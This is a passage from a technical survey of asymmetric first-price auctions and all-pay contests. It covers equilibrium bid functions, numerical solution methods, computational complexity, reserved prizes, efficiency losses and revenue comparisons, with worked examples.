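whatever the group sizes. Suppose that φ and ψ met at some bid, so that both groups made this bid at the same value v. Then p and q would be equal there, which means that φ′f(v)/F(v) = ψ′g(v)/G(v). Since g/G is larger than f/F, φ would have to be steeper than ψ. So φ can cross ψ only from below, and once above it, φ stays there. But at a shared top bid φ cannot be above ψ, because Alice's highest value is no higher than Bob's. It follows that φ lies below ψ at every serious bid before the top, and Bob needs a higher value than Alice to make the same bid. (In the uniform example G/F is constant up to a value of 1. Maskin and Riley's condition allows for this, as long as the ratio rises somewhere or Bob has values that Alice cannot have.)

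*Numerical Analysis of Asymmetric First Price Auctions* (Marshall, Meurer and colleagues, 1994) offers a different intuition, which is that facing a stronger rival affects a bidder in the same way as risk aversion. Suppose three bidders have values drawn uniformly from [0,1], and two of them collude, bidding as one using the higher of their two values. That value is below any given v with probability v². If the pair bids x when its value is ψ(x), then the third bidder, Alice, wins with a bid of x with probability ψ(x)². With a value of v, she therefore maximises (v − x)ψ(x)². The same bid maximises the square root of this expression, √(v − x) × ψ(x), which is the expected payoff of a bidder with square-root utility facing a single rival who has a uniform value and uses the same bidding rule as the pair. Alice is risk-neutral, but she bids exactly as that risk-averse bidder would, accepting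 less profit if she wins in exchange for a better chance of winning.

It isn't enough for Bob's values to be higher in the looser sense that G(v) is below F(v) at every value. In Maskin and Riley's counterexample, F(v) = 3v − v² and G(v) = 3v − 2v², each up to the value where it reaches 1. Bob's values tend to be higher, but G/F falls as the value rises, so a slightly higher bid improves Alice's chances by less against Bob than against a second bidder like herself, and at low values she bids less against him.

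A minimum bid can also change the ordering of the bid functions. Kaplan and Zamir found auctions with uniform values in which the two bid functions cross at an interior value, so each bidder bids more aggressively than the other over part of the range. They cross even though one bidder's values tend to be higher than the other's throughout the range above the minimum bid.

Lebrun extended the comparison beyond two bidders, deriving inequalities between bid functions when the bidders' value distributions satisfy relations of stochastic dominance.

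### When the groups have different top bids

When there are several strong bidders, the highest bid may no longer be the same in every group. Hubbard and Kirkegaard give the example of two art students and two billionaire collectors bidding for an old master. The collectors compete with each other at prices that no student would pay.

This seems to add unknowns, since each group now has its own top bid, but the two are linked. Let w be the highest value in Alice's group, y the group's highest bid, and z the value at which members of Bob's group bid y. Just above y, only Bob's group is bidding, so the slope q satisfies

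(b − 1)q = 1/(z − y).

Alice must not gain by going above y at her highest value, so bq can be at most 1/(w − y). Together these give b(w − y) ≤ (b − 1)(z − y). Just below y, p cannot be negative, and the formula for p then gives the opposite inequality. The two sides must therefore be equal, and

z = (bw − y)/(b − 1).

The only unknown is y, and once we know it, the formula gives z. Above z, the strong bidders play an ordinary symmetric auction among themselves. If the formula gives a z above the highest value in Bob's group, the groups instead share a top bid.

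In the earlier auction with two bidders uniform on [0,1] and two on [0,2], y is 0.81 and z is 1.19. A strong bidder's value exceeds z about 41% of the time. The strong group's highest bid is 1.13, whereas it would be 1 without the weak bidders.

The groups can have different top bids even when their highest values are fairly close. With two strong bidders, one weak bidder, and uniform values starting at zero, the groups' top bids differ once the strong bidders' highest value exceeds the weak bidder's by more than 23.61%. With three strong bidders and two weak ones, the threshold is 8.11%. Adding bidders to either group lowers it. If the weak group is large, its members bid close to their values, so a strong bidder who bids less than the weak group's highest value will almost certainly lose.

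Bidders can also skip bids in the middle of their range. Shen, Wang and Zuo (2019), in *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auction with Discrete Value Distributions*, give an example with four bidders whose values are discrete. One of them has a value of 9 or 20. It bids between 2 and 6 when its value is 9 and between 8 and 9 when its value is 20, but never between 6 and 8, although the other three all do. When its value is 20, it would earn 8.4 on average by bidding 6, but earns 11 by bidding 8. Its rivals' bids are so concentrated between 6 and 8 that outbidding nearly all of them is worth the higher price.

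### Formulas for uniform values

Vickrey thought that the case of two different uniform distributions resisted solution by analytical methods. Kaplan and Zamir solved it for any pair of intervals, with or without a minimum bid. Their main step is the one used above. The sum of the two equations is the derivative of a known expression, so integrating it gives the top bid and leaves a single equation to solve. When no minimum bid binds, the top bid is

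[h₁h₂ − (l₁ + l₂)²/4] / [(h₁ − l₁) + (h₂ − l₂)],

where l and h are the lowest and highest values of each bidder. With Alice's values on [0,1] and Bob's on [0.5, 1.5], it is 0.719.

The bid functions are usually complicated, with an exponential term when the lowest values differ, but some are simple. If Alice's value is uniform on [0,1], Bob's is uniform on [0.3, 1.1] and the minimum bid is 0.20, then Alice bids v/2 + 0.10 at values above 0.20, and Bob bids v/2 + 0.05. Alice's bid of x beats Bob when his value is below 2x − 0.1, which happens with probability (2x − 0.4)/0.8. Her expected payoff is therefore (v − x)(2x − 0.4)/0.8, which is largest at x = v/2 + 0.10.

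Outside the uniform case, Kaplan and Zamir list only a few solved examples, most of which use distributions that are powers of the value. In other cases, economists compute the bids numerically.

### Numerical solutions

Starting at a bid of zero, where both functions are known, and following the equations upwards fails as a numerical method. Marshall and colleagues explain why, using an auction between a single bidder, Alice, and a coalition of two. At zero, the equations require Alice's bid function to have a slope of 2/3 and the coalition's to have a slope of 1/2. All the higher derivatives there are zero, so a computer that starts at zero extends these two straight lines. The lines satisfy the equations, but at a value of 1 they give bids of 0.667 and 0.500, and the two sides must have the same top bid. The actual top bid is 37/64, or 0.578.

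Marshall and colleagues therefore worked backwards. They guessed the top bid, followed the equations down, and adjusted the guess until the solution arrived at zero. This "backward shooting" became the standard method, but it is delicate near the lower end. The uniform example makes it possible to see why. If we guess a top bid of t, the relation between the two functions becomes

(φ − x)(ψ − x) = x² + 2 − 3t.

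At the correct guess of 2/3, the last two terms cancel. A guess of 0.66 gives a solution in which both bidders bid zero when their value is about 0.14. With a guess of 0.67, the solution breaks down at a bid of 0.10, where φ and ψ both equal the bid and their slopes become infinite. An error of 0.003 in the guess becomes an error of 0.10 at the bottom. Getting within 0.001 at the bottom requires a guess accurate to about 0.0000003.

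The guess of 0.67 would be correct if the same auction had a minimum bid of 0.10. What happens at the bottom of the range barely affects the top bid, so the top bid must be extremely precise to determine what happens there.

To keep the errors small, Marshall and colleagues divided the range of bids into short pieces and used a series expansion on each. They also solved for the ratio of value to bid, which varies less than the value itself. Fibich and Gavish (2011), in *Numerical simulations of asymmetric first-price auctions*, showed that such refinements cannot remove the instability, which is inherent in backward shooting and gets worse as the number of bidders grows. They proposed treating the auction as a boundary-value problem instead. This method imposes the conditions at both ends and repeatedly corrects the whole solution until it satisfies the equations in between, so an error at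 one end does not grow on the way to the other.

*Asymmetric First-Price Auctions* explains the instability of backward shooting by treating the equations as a dynamical system. The point where all bids and values are zero behaves like a saddle point, so nearby solutions move away from it unless they are on exactly the right path. Backward shooting starts at a distance and has to reach this point. It is much easier to start at the point and leave in a permitted direction, which makes forward solutions possible again for values with power-law distributions.

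The uniform example is such a case. For any positive c, the functions

2x/(1 + cx²) and 2x/(1 − cx²)

start at zero and satisfy both equations. Take c = 1 and follow them upwards until the second is twice the first, which happens at a bid of 0.577, where the first is 0.866. Bob's highest value should be twice Alice's, so this is the top. Dividing every amount by 0.866, as if changing the currency, makes Alice's highest value 1 and the top bid 0.667. With other distributions, a change of currency would alter the equations, and the trick would not work.

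*Numerical Solution of Asymmetric Auctions* avoids differential equations by restricting bidders to finitely many bids and finding the values at which a bidder is indifferent between two bids. As the grid of bids becomes finer, the equilibria converge to the equilibrium of the continuous auction, although the proof assumes that the top bid is known.

Applied work uses several of these methods. *The Option Value of Contract Duration* (2024), a study of US timber auctions, approximates a separate inverse bid function for each of two types of bidder and solves for the unknown top bid at the same time. *Procurements with Bidder Asymmetry in Cost and Risk-Aversion* (2021) converts procurement auctions, which the lowest bidder wins, into equivalent auctions that the highest bidder wins, solves those with Fibich and Gavish's method, and converts the bids back. It also extends the method to bidders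 who differ in risk aversion.

### How hard equilibria are to compute

Numerical methods that work on examples are not guaranteed to work on every auction. Computer scientists ask whether an algorithm can always find an equilibrium in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

*Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* showed in July 2026 that a symmetric equilibrium can be computed efficiently for identical bidders with independent values. The result covers continuous values and a finite set of bids, where no general formula for the bids exists. The algorithm guesses how much a bidder with the highest possible value earns on average, then works out the strategy from the highest bid down. In the earlier auction with two uniform bidders and bids in multiples of 0.1, suppose a bidder with value 1 earns 0.501 by bidding 0.4. That bid must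 then win with probability 0.835, which requires the rival to start bidding 0.4 at a value of 0.67. Each lower threshold follows from the ones above it. If the guess is too high, the lowest threshold is above zero, so the algorithm can approach the right guess by repeatedly halving the range of possible guesses. Each extra digit of accuracy adds only modestly to the running time.

This resembles backward shooting and requires that there be only one number to guess. Bidders who differ may each earn a different amount at their highest value, so there may be several guesses to adjust at once, with no simple way to tell which is too high.

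The hardness results so far concern bidders who differ in general ways. Many of them use the class PPAD, which contains problems that always have a solution but that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve in general. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary finite game is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in this class. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved in 2024 that finding a mixed equilibrium of a first-price auction is equally hard when priors are subjective, so that Alice and Carol may disagree about the distribution of Bob's value. In 2025, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues studied auctions where bidders agree about the distribution but values can be correlated, and showed that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price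 Auctions with Correlated Priors* that finding an approximate mixed equilibrium of such an auction is PPAD-complete, even if bidders have only three possible bids.

Chen and colleagues' proof uses bidders' behaviour to do arithmetic. The probability that a bidder makes the higher of two bids represents a number between 0 and 1. Auctions among up to four bidders force one such number to be the sum of two others, or 1 minus another. Every participant in an auction affects all the others, so the output of a calculation would disturb its inputs. To prevent this, the proof uses a set of auctions that copies one bidder's behaviour to another without giving the first bidder any reason to change.

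This construction needs correlated values, because the correlation determines which bidders compete with each other. In each draw of values, only a few bidders have a real interest in the item. If values are independent, competition can't be restricted in this way, and any bidder may compete with any other.

| Priors | Values and bids | Ties | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, identical | Continuous values, discrete bids | Fair lottery | Efficient to high accuracy | *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* |
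| Independent, identical, piecewise polynomial | Both continuous | Fair lottery | Exact equilibrium, efficient | *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* |
| Independent, different | Discrete values, continuous bids | Tied bidder with the highest value wins | Efficient apart from a search for the top bid | Shen and colleagues |
| Subjective, independent | Both discrete | Fair lottery | Pure: NP-complete to decide; mixed: PPAD-complete | Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2024 |
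| Common, correlated | Both discrete | Fair lottery | Pure: NP-hard to decide | Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2025 |
| Common, correlated | Both discrete | Fair lottery | Mixed: PPAD-complete | Chen and colleagues |

The auctions in this section, with independent values, known groups and fair ties, fall between these cases. Chen and colleagues describe the complexity of the independent case as wide open. They report that in 2023 Chen and Peng found an algorithm for continuous values and discrete bids. It is efficient at any fixed accuracy, but its running time may grow very fast as the required accuracy increases. Chen and Peng also proved that the problem becomes PPAD-complete if the auction can have a special rule for breaking ties between two or three bidders.

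Tie-breaking matters for Shen and colleagues' algorithm too. Suppose Bob's value is always 1 and Alice's is 1 or 2 with equal probability. If a fair lottery breaks ties and bids are continuous, this auction has no equilibrium. If Bob bids 1, Alice wants to bid just above 1 when her value is 2, and there is no lowest such bid. If tied bidders instead enter a second-price auction, Alice can bid exactly 1 and still win. Under this rule, Shen and colleagues prove that every auction with independent discrete values has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm also guesses the top bid and works down, but it uses explicit formulas instead of the differential equations because each bidder's value stays constant over a range of bids.

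None of the hardness results applies directly to an auction with two groups and independent values, because they concern worst cases with many different bidders. An auction with two groups requires only two bid functions.

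## All-pay contests with two or more groups

In an all-pay contest, raising a bid costs the same whether the bidder wins or loses. This makes a contest between two bidders from different groups easier to solve than a first-price auction between them. With three or more bidders, it can also lead some to give up altogether.

### Pairing values that lead to the same bid

Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, solved the contest between two bidders. Let Alice's values have distribution F and density f, and Bob's have distribution G and density g. Suppose that Alice, with value v, and Bob, with value w, make the same bid x. If Alice raises her bid by a tiny amount dx, she pays dx more for certain. In return she wins a prize worth v whenever Bob's bid lies in the small interval she has just passed. If his value rises by dw over that interval, the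 probability of this is g(w)dw. In equilibrium the gain must equal the cost, and the same holds for Bob:

v g(w) dw = dx and w f(v) dv = dx.

Only the change in the bid appears here, not its level, so dividing one condition by the other eliminates the bids. Let k(v) be the value at which Bob bids what Alice bids at v. Then

k′(v) = k(v) f(v) / (v g(k(v))).

Once we know k, the second condition gives the slope of Alice's bid, which is k(v)f(v). Bob's bids follow from the pairing.

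The equation also needs a starting point. As in a first-price auction, the two bidders must have the same highest bid, so Alice's highest value is matched to Bob's highest value. But the equation for k does not contain the top bid, so there is no need to guess it first.

Suppose that Alice's values are uniform on [0, 1/2], so f = 2, and Bob's are uniform on [0,1], so g = 1. (Amann and Leininger state their theorem for two bidders with values on [0,1], but the same steps work.) The equation becomes k′ = 2k/v, and its solutions are k(v) = cv² for any constant c. Alice's value of 1/2 must match Bob's value of 1, so c is 4 and

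k(v) = 4v².

The slope of Alice's bid is 8v², so she bids 8v³/3. Bob, with value w, bids what Alice would bid at √w/2, which is w^(3/2)/3. Each bids at most 1/3. The earlier comparison of known and unknown groups used these strategies.

The condition at the top is necessary. With c = 2, the bids would satisfy the same local conditions, but Alice would never bid more than 0.17 while Bob would bid up to 0.47, so he could save money by bidding less.

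| Alice's value | Bob's value at the same bid | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.021 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.042 |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.171 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.333 |

The two strategies cross at a value of 1/4. Alice bids more than Bob would with the same value if that value is above 1/4, and less if it is below, where her bids rarely beat his. A bid of 0.01 wins 10% of the time for Alice and 31% of the time for Bob.

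On average Alice bids 1/12 and Bob bids 2/15. Alice wins a third of the contests and nets 1/24 on average, while Bob nets 4/15.

### Low values that are not worth a bid

In this example, both bidders bid more than zero at every positive value. In other cases, k reaches the bottom of Bob's range before it reaches the bottom of Alice's, and Alice then bids zero at her lowest values.

Amann and Leininger give a case that is easy to solve. Let F(v) = v² and G(v) = v⁵, as if Alice bid for a coalition of two and Bob for a coalition of five, each using the highest of its members' uniform values. The equation becomes k′ = 2/(5k³), and the solution that matches 1 with 1 is

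k(v) = ((8v − 3)/5)^(1/4).

This reaches zero at v = 3/8. Alice bids nothing at lower values, which she has 14% of the time, while Bob always bids.

The bidder with the higher average of 1/v, the cost of a unit of effort relative to the prize, stays out of the contest when their value is low. Here that bidder is Alice, whose average is 2, compared with 5/4 for Bob. If the averages are equal, or both infinite, as with uniform values that start at zero, neither bidder stays out.

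A difference between the bidders also matters less when both values are nearly certain. Amann and Leininger prove that as both value distributions become concentrated at 1, the distribution of each bidder's bids approaches the uniform distribution on [0,1]. This is the mixed equilibrium of the contest in which everyone knows that the prize is worth 1 to each bidder.

### An explicit solution for two bidders

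The equation for k requires densities, so it does not apply when a value has positive probability, and there is no general formula for its solution. *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions* (Ding, September 2026) removed both limitations by describing each bidder by rank instead of value.

Let Q(p) be the value that a bidder's own value falls below with probability p. Alice's median value, for example, is Q(0.5). For each bidder, add up 1/Q over all ranks above p:

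S(p) = ∫ₚ¹ dt/Q(t).

Alice at rank p and Bob at rank q make the same bid when S is the same for both. The slope of each bidder's bid with respect to rank equals the prize's value to the rival who makes the same bid. Integrating these slopes gives the bids, so the solution requires only integrals and inverses of known functions.

In the uniform example, Alice's Q(p) is p/2 and her S(p) is −2 ln p, while Bob's S(q) is −ln q. The two S values are equal when q = p². Alice's median (p = 0.5) therefore corresponds to Bob's 25th percentile (q = 0.25), and the value at both is 0.25, as in the table.

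Working with ranks handles values that have positive probability. Such a value occupies a whole interval of ranks, and if the bid rises over that interval, a bidder with that value is in effect randomising. In one of Ding's examples, Alice's value is uniform on [0,1], while Bob's is equally likely to come from the same distribution or to be exactly 1. Bob bids 0.202v^(3/2) when his value is below 1 and randomises between 0.202 and 0.596 when it is 1. Alice bids 0.906v³ at values up to 0.607 and v − 0.404 at higher ones.

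The solution covers values that are continuous, discrete or a mixture of the two, including distributions with gaps and bidders whose values have different ranges. It requires only that values be private, independent and bounded, and that neither bidder have a value of zero with positive probability. Ding also proves that the equilibrium is unique, apart from changes that have probability zero.

The formula shows that if Bob's values improve, his bids tend to rise, and Alice is no better off at any value and may be worse off. An earlier paper by René Kirkegaard showed this for smooth distributions.

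However, neither Bob nor Alice necessarily gains from their own improvement. In another of Ding's examples, Bob's value is always 2 and Alice's is uniform on [0,1]. Alice bids nothing at values below 0.607, but at a value of 1 she nets 0.213. If her value were always 1, she would net nothing, because Bob would respond by bidding more aggressively.

The method works only for independent private values. When the prize's value to one bidder depends on the other's information, the matching condition no longer separates into one integral for each bidder.

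### Three or more contestants

The earlier first-price auction with two bidders uniform on [0,1] and two on [0,2] had a weak group that bid up to 0.81. Suppose that the same four people enter an all-pay contest. If only the two strong contestants compete, each bids w²/4 at value w. A bid of x then beats one of them with probability √x, and both with probability x. A weak contestant with value v who bids x would net

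vx − x,

which is never positive, because v is at most 1. So there is an equilibrium in which the weak contestants never bid, whatever their values. One of them nevertheless has the highest value of all four an eighth of the time. In the first-price auction they had nothing to lose by bidding.

Parreiras (2007), in *Asymmetric auctions and risk aversion within independent private values*, identified the possibility that some contestants may never exert effort in a contest among many different contestants. With two contestants, or with any number of identical ones, everyone exerts some effort with positive probability.

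Weak contestants start bidding again when their values improve, but their bids stay close to zero over most of the range and then climb steeply. If their highest possible value is 1.2 instead of 1, there is an equilibrium in which a weak contestant with value v bids 1.125 × (v/1.2)¹⁶ and a strong one with value w bids 1.125 × (w/2)^(16/7). The weak contestant bids 0.01 at a value of 0.90, 0.28 at 1.10 and 1.125 at 1.20.

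The weak group finds it harder to compete when there are more strong contestants. If all values are drawn from uniform distributions starting at zero and there are b strong contestants, the weak group stays out when its highest possible value is at most (b − 1)/b times the strong group's. With ten strong contestants, for example, the weak group stays out if its highest possible value is 10% lower than the strong group's.

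In *Contests with heterogeneous agents* (2006), Parreiras and Rubinchik give an explicit solution for uniform values with a different range for each contestant. In *Ex ante heterogeneity in all-pay many-player auctions with Pareto distribution of costs* (2020), they describe contestants by their cost of effort, which corresponds to 1/v. Each contestant's cost follows a Pareto distribution with its own lower bound. This includes the case where values are uniform between zero and a maximum. They prove that such a contest has a unique equilibrium, in which contestants with high enough lower bounds are never active.

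Among the active contestants, the distribution of the highest effort depends only on the average of these bounds. Spreading the bounds around the same average lowers total effort. For example, three contestants with values uniform on [0,1] and cost bounds of 1 each exert an average total effort of 0.50. If their bounds are 0.7, 1 and 1.3, the total falls to 0.48, but the highest effort still averages 1/3.

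Contestants may also skip a range of effort levels. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Preferential Treatment may Hurt*, explains why, by asking whether a third contestant would join a contest between two others. To win, Carol must beat both Alice and Bob. If Alice bids x at value v and Bob bids x at value w, Carol's chance of winning rises with her bid at the rate

F(v)/v + G(w)/w.

With uniform values that start at zero, both ratios are constant. If the lowest values are above zero, as when values are uniform on [1,2], the ratios rise with value. Each extra unit of effort then improves Carol's chances by more than the one before, at the same cost, so she should either bid enough to beat everyone or not bid at all.

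For example, if Alice's and Bob's values are both uniform on [1,2], they bid up to 1.50 when Carol is absent. If Carol had a value of 1.60 and bid 0.625 against those strategies, she would lose 0.225 on average, because she would win only a quarter of the time. A bid of 1.50 would win for certain and earn her 0.10. If her value were 1.40, she would do best to stay out.

Alice and Bob would respond if Carol sometimes bid that much, but the jump may remain. *Contests with three or more heterogeneous agents* (Parreiras and Rubinchik, 2010) shows that differences in value distributions or attitudes to risk can lead a contestant to drop out completely or follow an "all-or-nothing" strategy. Neither happens in a pure-strategy equilibrium where effort rises with value if there are only two contestants or all contestants are identical.

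If Alice and Bob are the only contestants and Alice never bids within some range, Bob has no reason to bid there either. Alice could then lower her bids just above that range without losing more often. With three contestants, Alice's two rivals can keep competing within the range.

Kirkegaard constructs an equilibrium of this kind with three contestants whose values follow the same distribution but whose costs differ. One contestant has a spending limit and competes with the strongest contestant up to that limit. The third either stays out or spends more than the limit, competing there with the strongest.

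This is why three or more contestants are harder to analyse. While all members of two groups are active, dividing their conditions still eliminates the bids and leaves one equation for k, whatever the group sizes. But we must first know who is active at each level of effort, and that depends on the solution.

Proving that an equilibrium exists is less of a problem. Kirkegaard relies on Athey's theorem to show that there is an equilibrium in which effort rises with value. *On monotone pure-strategy Bayesian-Nash equilibria of a generalized contest* (Prokopovych and Yannelis, 2023) develops another approach for single-prize contests, including ones where the highest effort does not always win.

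Betto and Thomas (2024), in *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, study contestants who have no private information and whose efforts can change the value of the prize. They find exactly one equilibrium with two contestants, but there may be several with more than two. They also find equilibria in which only two contestants take part when the contestants can be clearly ranked by their costs relative to the prize.

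### Many contestants and many prizes

Very large contests are simpler again, provided that the number of prizes grows too. *Large Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) shows how to approximate their equilibrium outcomes without solving the contest. The approximation uses a single agent whose type could be any in the population. Higher types get better prizes, so a type at the 70th percentile of the population gets the prize at the 70th percentile of the prizes. The effort for each prize is set so that no type would prefer another type's prize and effort, and the payment formula for identical bidders gives these efforts.

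Suppose half of the contestants have values uniform on [0, 1], half have values uniform on [0, 1/2], and the prizes are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. A contestant with value v is at percentile H(v), where H is the mixture of the two distributions, so they receive a prize of about H(v). Effort rises with v at the rate vH′(v), which gives the same strategy as in the earlier two-agent contest with unknown groups, where H(v) was the chance of winning the only prize. Here, both groups use approximately this strategy even if everyone knows who belongs to which group.

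Celis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for admissions contests by constructing a shared strategy from which nobody gains much by deviating. Olszewski and Siegel's result is about the equilibria themselves, so it also bounds how far equilibrium outcomes can be from the approximation.

Bodoh-Creed and Hickman (2018) use a continuum of students in the same way to study competition for college places. The students belong to groups, and the rules may favour one group through an admissions preference, which changes how colleges compare students across groups, or a quota, which gives each group a separate pool of places. In the large contest, the two policies produce the same equilibrium investments and outcomes.

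### Prizes reserved for one group

Conferences sometimes give a best student paper award as well as a best paper award. Elkind and colleagues analyse such contests, which have open prizes for everyone and reserved prizes for a target group. As before, each agent belongs to the target group with probability μ, and nobody observes anyone else's group. Reserved prizes create a difference between the groups even if abilities follow the same distribution in both, because members of the target group have more to gain from the same output.

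Let Alice belong to the target group, with ability density f, and let Bob be an outsider, with ability density g. This time k runs from Bob's ability to Alice's: she produces as much at ability k(v) as he does at v. Let A be the rate at which an agent's expected open prize rises with the share of agents it outperforms, and let B be the corresponding rate for reserved prizes. Elkind and colleagues' conditions for the two groups combine into

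(v − k) A [μf(k)k′ + (1 − μ)g(v)] = k B μf(k)k′.

The left side is Bob's advantage in competing for the open prizes, which comes from his higher ability at the same output. The right side is what Alice gains from the reserved prizes by overtaking other members. Without reserved prizes, B is zero, so k = v, which gives the earlier shared strategy based on the mixture of the two ability distributions.

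After solving this one equation, we can integrate to find outsiders' output and then use the pairing to find members' output up to the highest level that any outsider produces. Members with abilities above k(1) produce more than every outsider and compete only with one another.

A contest with two agents can be solved by hand. Suppose abilities are uniform on [0,1] in both groups, μ is 1/2, and there is one open prize and one reserved prize, each worth 1/2. The equation becomes (v − k)(k′ + 1) = kk′, and the solution that starts at zero is k(v) = v/√2. An outsider with ability v produces 0.213v². A member with ability up to 0.707 produces 0.427v², exactly twice as much as an equally able outsider. Above that ability, a member produces 0.088 + v²/4. At an ability of 1, a member produces 0.338 and an outsider produces 0.213.

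Members of the target group can produce more than outsiders even when members tend to be less able. Elkind and colleagues compute an example with five agents, the same two prizes and μ = 1/2. Ability has distribution function √v in the target group, with mean 1/3, and is uniform outside it, with mean 1/2. Members still produce 0.103 on average, compared with 0.052 for outsiders.

When every prize is reserved, outsiders produce nothing, and members behave as if outsiders were competitors with zero ability. In the two-agent example, a member produces v²/4 when there is a single reserved prize of 1, compared with v²/2 when the prize is open. She produces less because half of the time her rival is an outsider, and she gets the reserved prize without any effort.

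With more agents, a member is less likely to be the only one from the group in the contest. For twenty agents with uniformly distributed abilities, Elkind and colleagues' formulas imply that members produce more for a reserved prize than for an open one of the same size, unless μ is below about 1.7%.

Chawla and Hartline's theorem shows that the equilibrium is unique when all prizes are open or all are reserved. It does not apply when a contest offers both kinds, because the value of a higher place then depends on both an agent's ability and the agent's group, so a single number can no longer describe the agent.

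Elkind and colleagues left uniqueness open in that case. Ding's proof does not settle it, because it concerns two bidders competing for one prize on equal terms. Even when members of each group share a smooth, increasing strategy, the standard theorem on differential equations does not establish uniqueness, because it does not apply at zero, where both sides of the equation for k vanish. In the two-agent example, every other solution breaks down before it reaches zero, so there is only one equilibrium of that form. This does not rule out equilibria in which two members of the target group use different strategies.

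## Effects on efficiency, revenue and the design of rules

When all bidders use the same strategy and bids rise with value, the item always goes to whoever values it most, but it may not when different groups use different strategies. In the first-price auction where Alice's value is uniform on [0,1] and Bob's on [0,2], Alice bids more than Bob would at the same value, so she sometimes wins when his value is higher. She wins a third of the auctions but has the higher value in only a quarter of them, so one auction in twelve goes to the bidder with the lower value.

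Most of these mistakes are small. The winner's value averages 1.063, compared with 1.083 if the bidder with the higher value always won, a loss of 1.9%. In an all-pay contest between the same two bidders, the strategies cross, so each bidder sometimes wins when the other has the higher value. The bidder with the lower value wins one contest in eight, and the loss is 3.1%.

### How much value a first-price auction can lose

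Computer scientists measure such losses by the price of anarchy. For an auction, this is the lowest possible ratio of the winner's average value in equilibrium to the average highest value. Jin and Lu (2022) proved in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* that it is exactly 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, for first-price auctions with independent values. Earlier work had only shown that it lay between 74.3% and 86.9%.

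Most asymmetric auctions have no formula for their equilibria, so Jin and Lu work backwards from the bids. Let Bⱼ(x) be the probability that bidder j bids less than x. The value at which bidder i bids x must then be

x + 1/Σⱼ≠ᵢ [Bⱼ′(x)/Bⱼ(x)],

which is the usual equilibrium condition solved for the value instead of the bid. The bid distributions therefore determine both the values and the strategies. Jin and Lu modify these distributions step by step, never raising the efficiency ratio, until they reach the worst case.

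The worst case resembles their earlier auction between one strong bidder, H, and a group of weak ones, except that H's value is always 1 and there are very many weak bidders. H bids zero a quarter of the time and often still wins, paying nothing. A weak bidder with a value of 0.45 bids 0.17, and H bids less than that 56% of the time.

The expected loss is exactly 1/e², or about 13.5%. For t between 1 and 2, a weak bidder with value 1 − te^(2−2t) bids 1 − t²e^(2−2t). H bids less than this with probability t²/4, and all the weak bidders bid less than this with probability 4e^(2t−4)/t². If the highest weak bid is at t and beats H, the loss is te^(2−2t). Multiplying this loss by the probability that H bids less and by the density of the highest weak bid gives 2(t − 1)/e², which integrates to 1/e² from 1 to 2. A weak bidder wins about a third of the time, and the winning weak bidder's value averages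 0.59.

This auction also has fully efficient equilibria, but in the earlier version Jin and Lu gave H a small chance of a zero value, which eliminates them. The bound is therefore the same even if bidders always play the most efficient equilibrium available. If values can be correlated, the bound falls to 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, again for both the best and the worst equilibrium. If a mediator privately recommends bids, there is always a fully efficient equilibrium in which bidders follow the recommendations.

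### Which auction earns more

Revenue equivalence fails here because the first-price and second-price auctions can have different winners. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 how revenue depends on who wins. If the lowest types earn nothing, average revenue equals the average "virtual value" of the winner, which is

v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

for a bidder with value v. Giving this bidder a better chance of winning also raises the utility of every type above it, and the subtracted term is what this costs the seller.

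In the example, Alice's virtual value is 2v − 1 and Bob's is 2v − 2. At equal values, the seller is better off by 1 if Alice wins. If Bob's value is higher by y, this advantage shrinks to 1 − 2y, which is negative when y exceeds 1/2. In a first-price auction, Alice sometimes wins when Bob's value is higher. This usually helps the seller, but it hurts the seller when the gap exceeds 1/2, as when Alice has a value of 0.90 and wins even though Bob's value is 0.53 higher.

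Maskin and Riley concluded that virtual values could not be used to determine whether a first-price or a second-price auction earns more, and they used the equations for the bids instead. In *Ranking Asymmetric Auctions using the Dispersive Order*, Kirkegaard (2011) showed that virtual values can be used for this if one fixes Alice's value and averages over Bob's. Suppose Alice wins the first-price auction whenever Bob's value exceeds hers by less than d. The seller then earns (d − d²)/2 more on average than in a second-price auction. This gain is never negative, because d is at most 1 in this example, and its average over Alice's values is 0.042.

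| Average payoff | Seller | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 0.417 | 0.083 | 0.583 | 1.083 |
| First-price | 0.459 | 0.097 | 0.507 | 1.063 |

Maskin and Riley proved that, under conditional stochastic dominance, the weak bidder prefers the first-price auction and the strong bidder prefers the second-price auction. They also found that the first-price auction raises more revenue when the strong bidder's distribution is the weak bidder's shifted upwards, and when it is the weak bidder's stretched to include higher values, as in the example.

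Kirkegaard (2012), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Ranking Asymmetric Auctions*, covers both cases with one condition. Let r(v) be the value at which Bob is at the same percentile as Alice is at v. As Kaplan and Zamir state it, the first-price auction earns more if conditional stochastic dominance holds, there are no atoms, and

∫ᵥ^r(v) [f(v) − g(y)] dy ≥ 0 for every v.

So Bob's density must be lower on average than Alice's density at v. In the example, r(v) is 2v, Alice's density is 1 and Bob's is 1/2, so the condition holds. Roughly, the absolute difference between the bidders must grow with value while the relative difference shrinks. A reserve price does not change this ranking.

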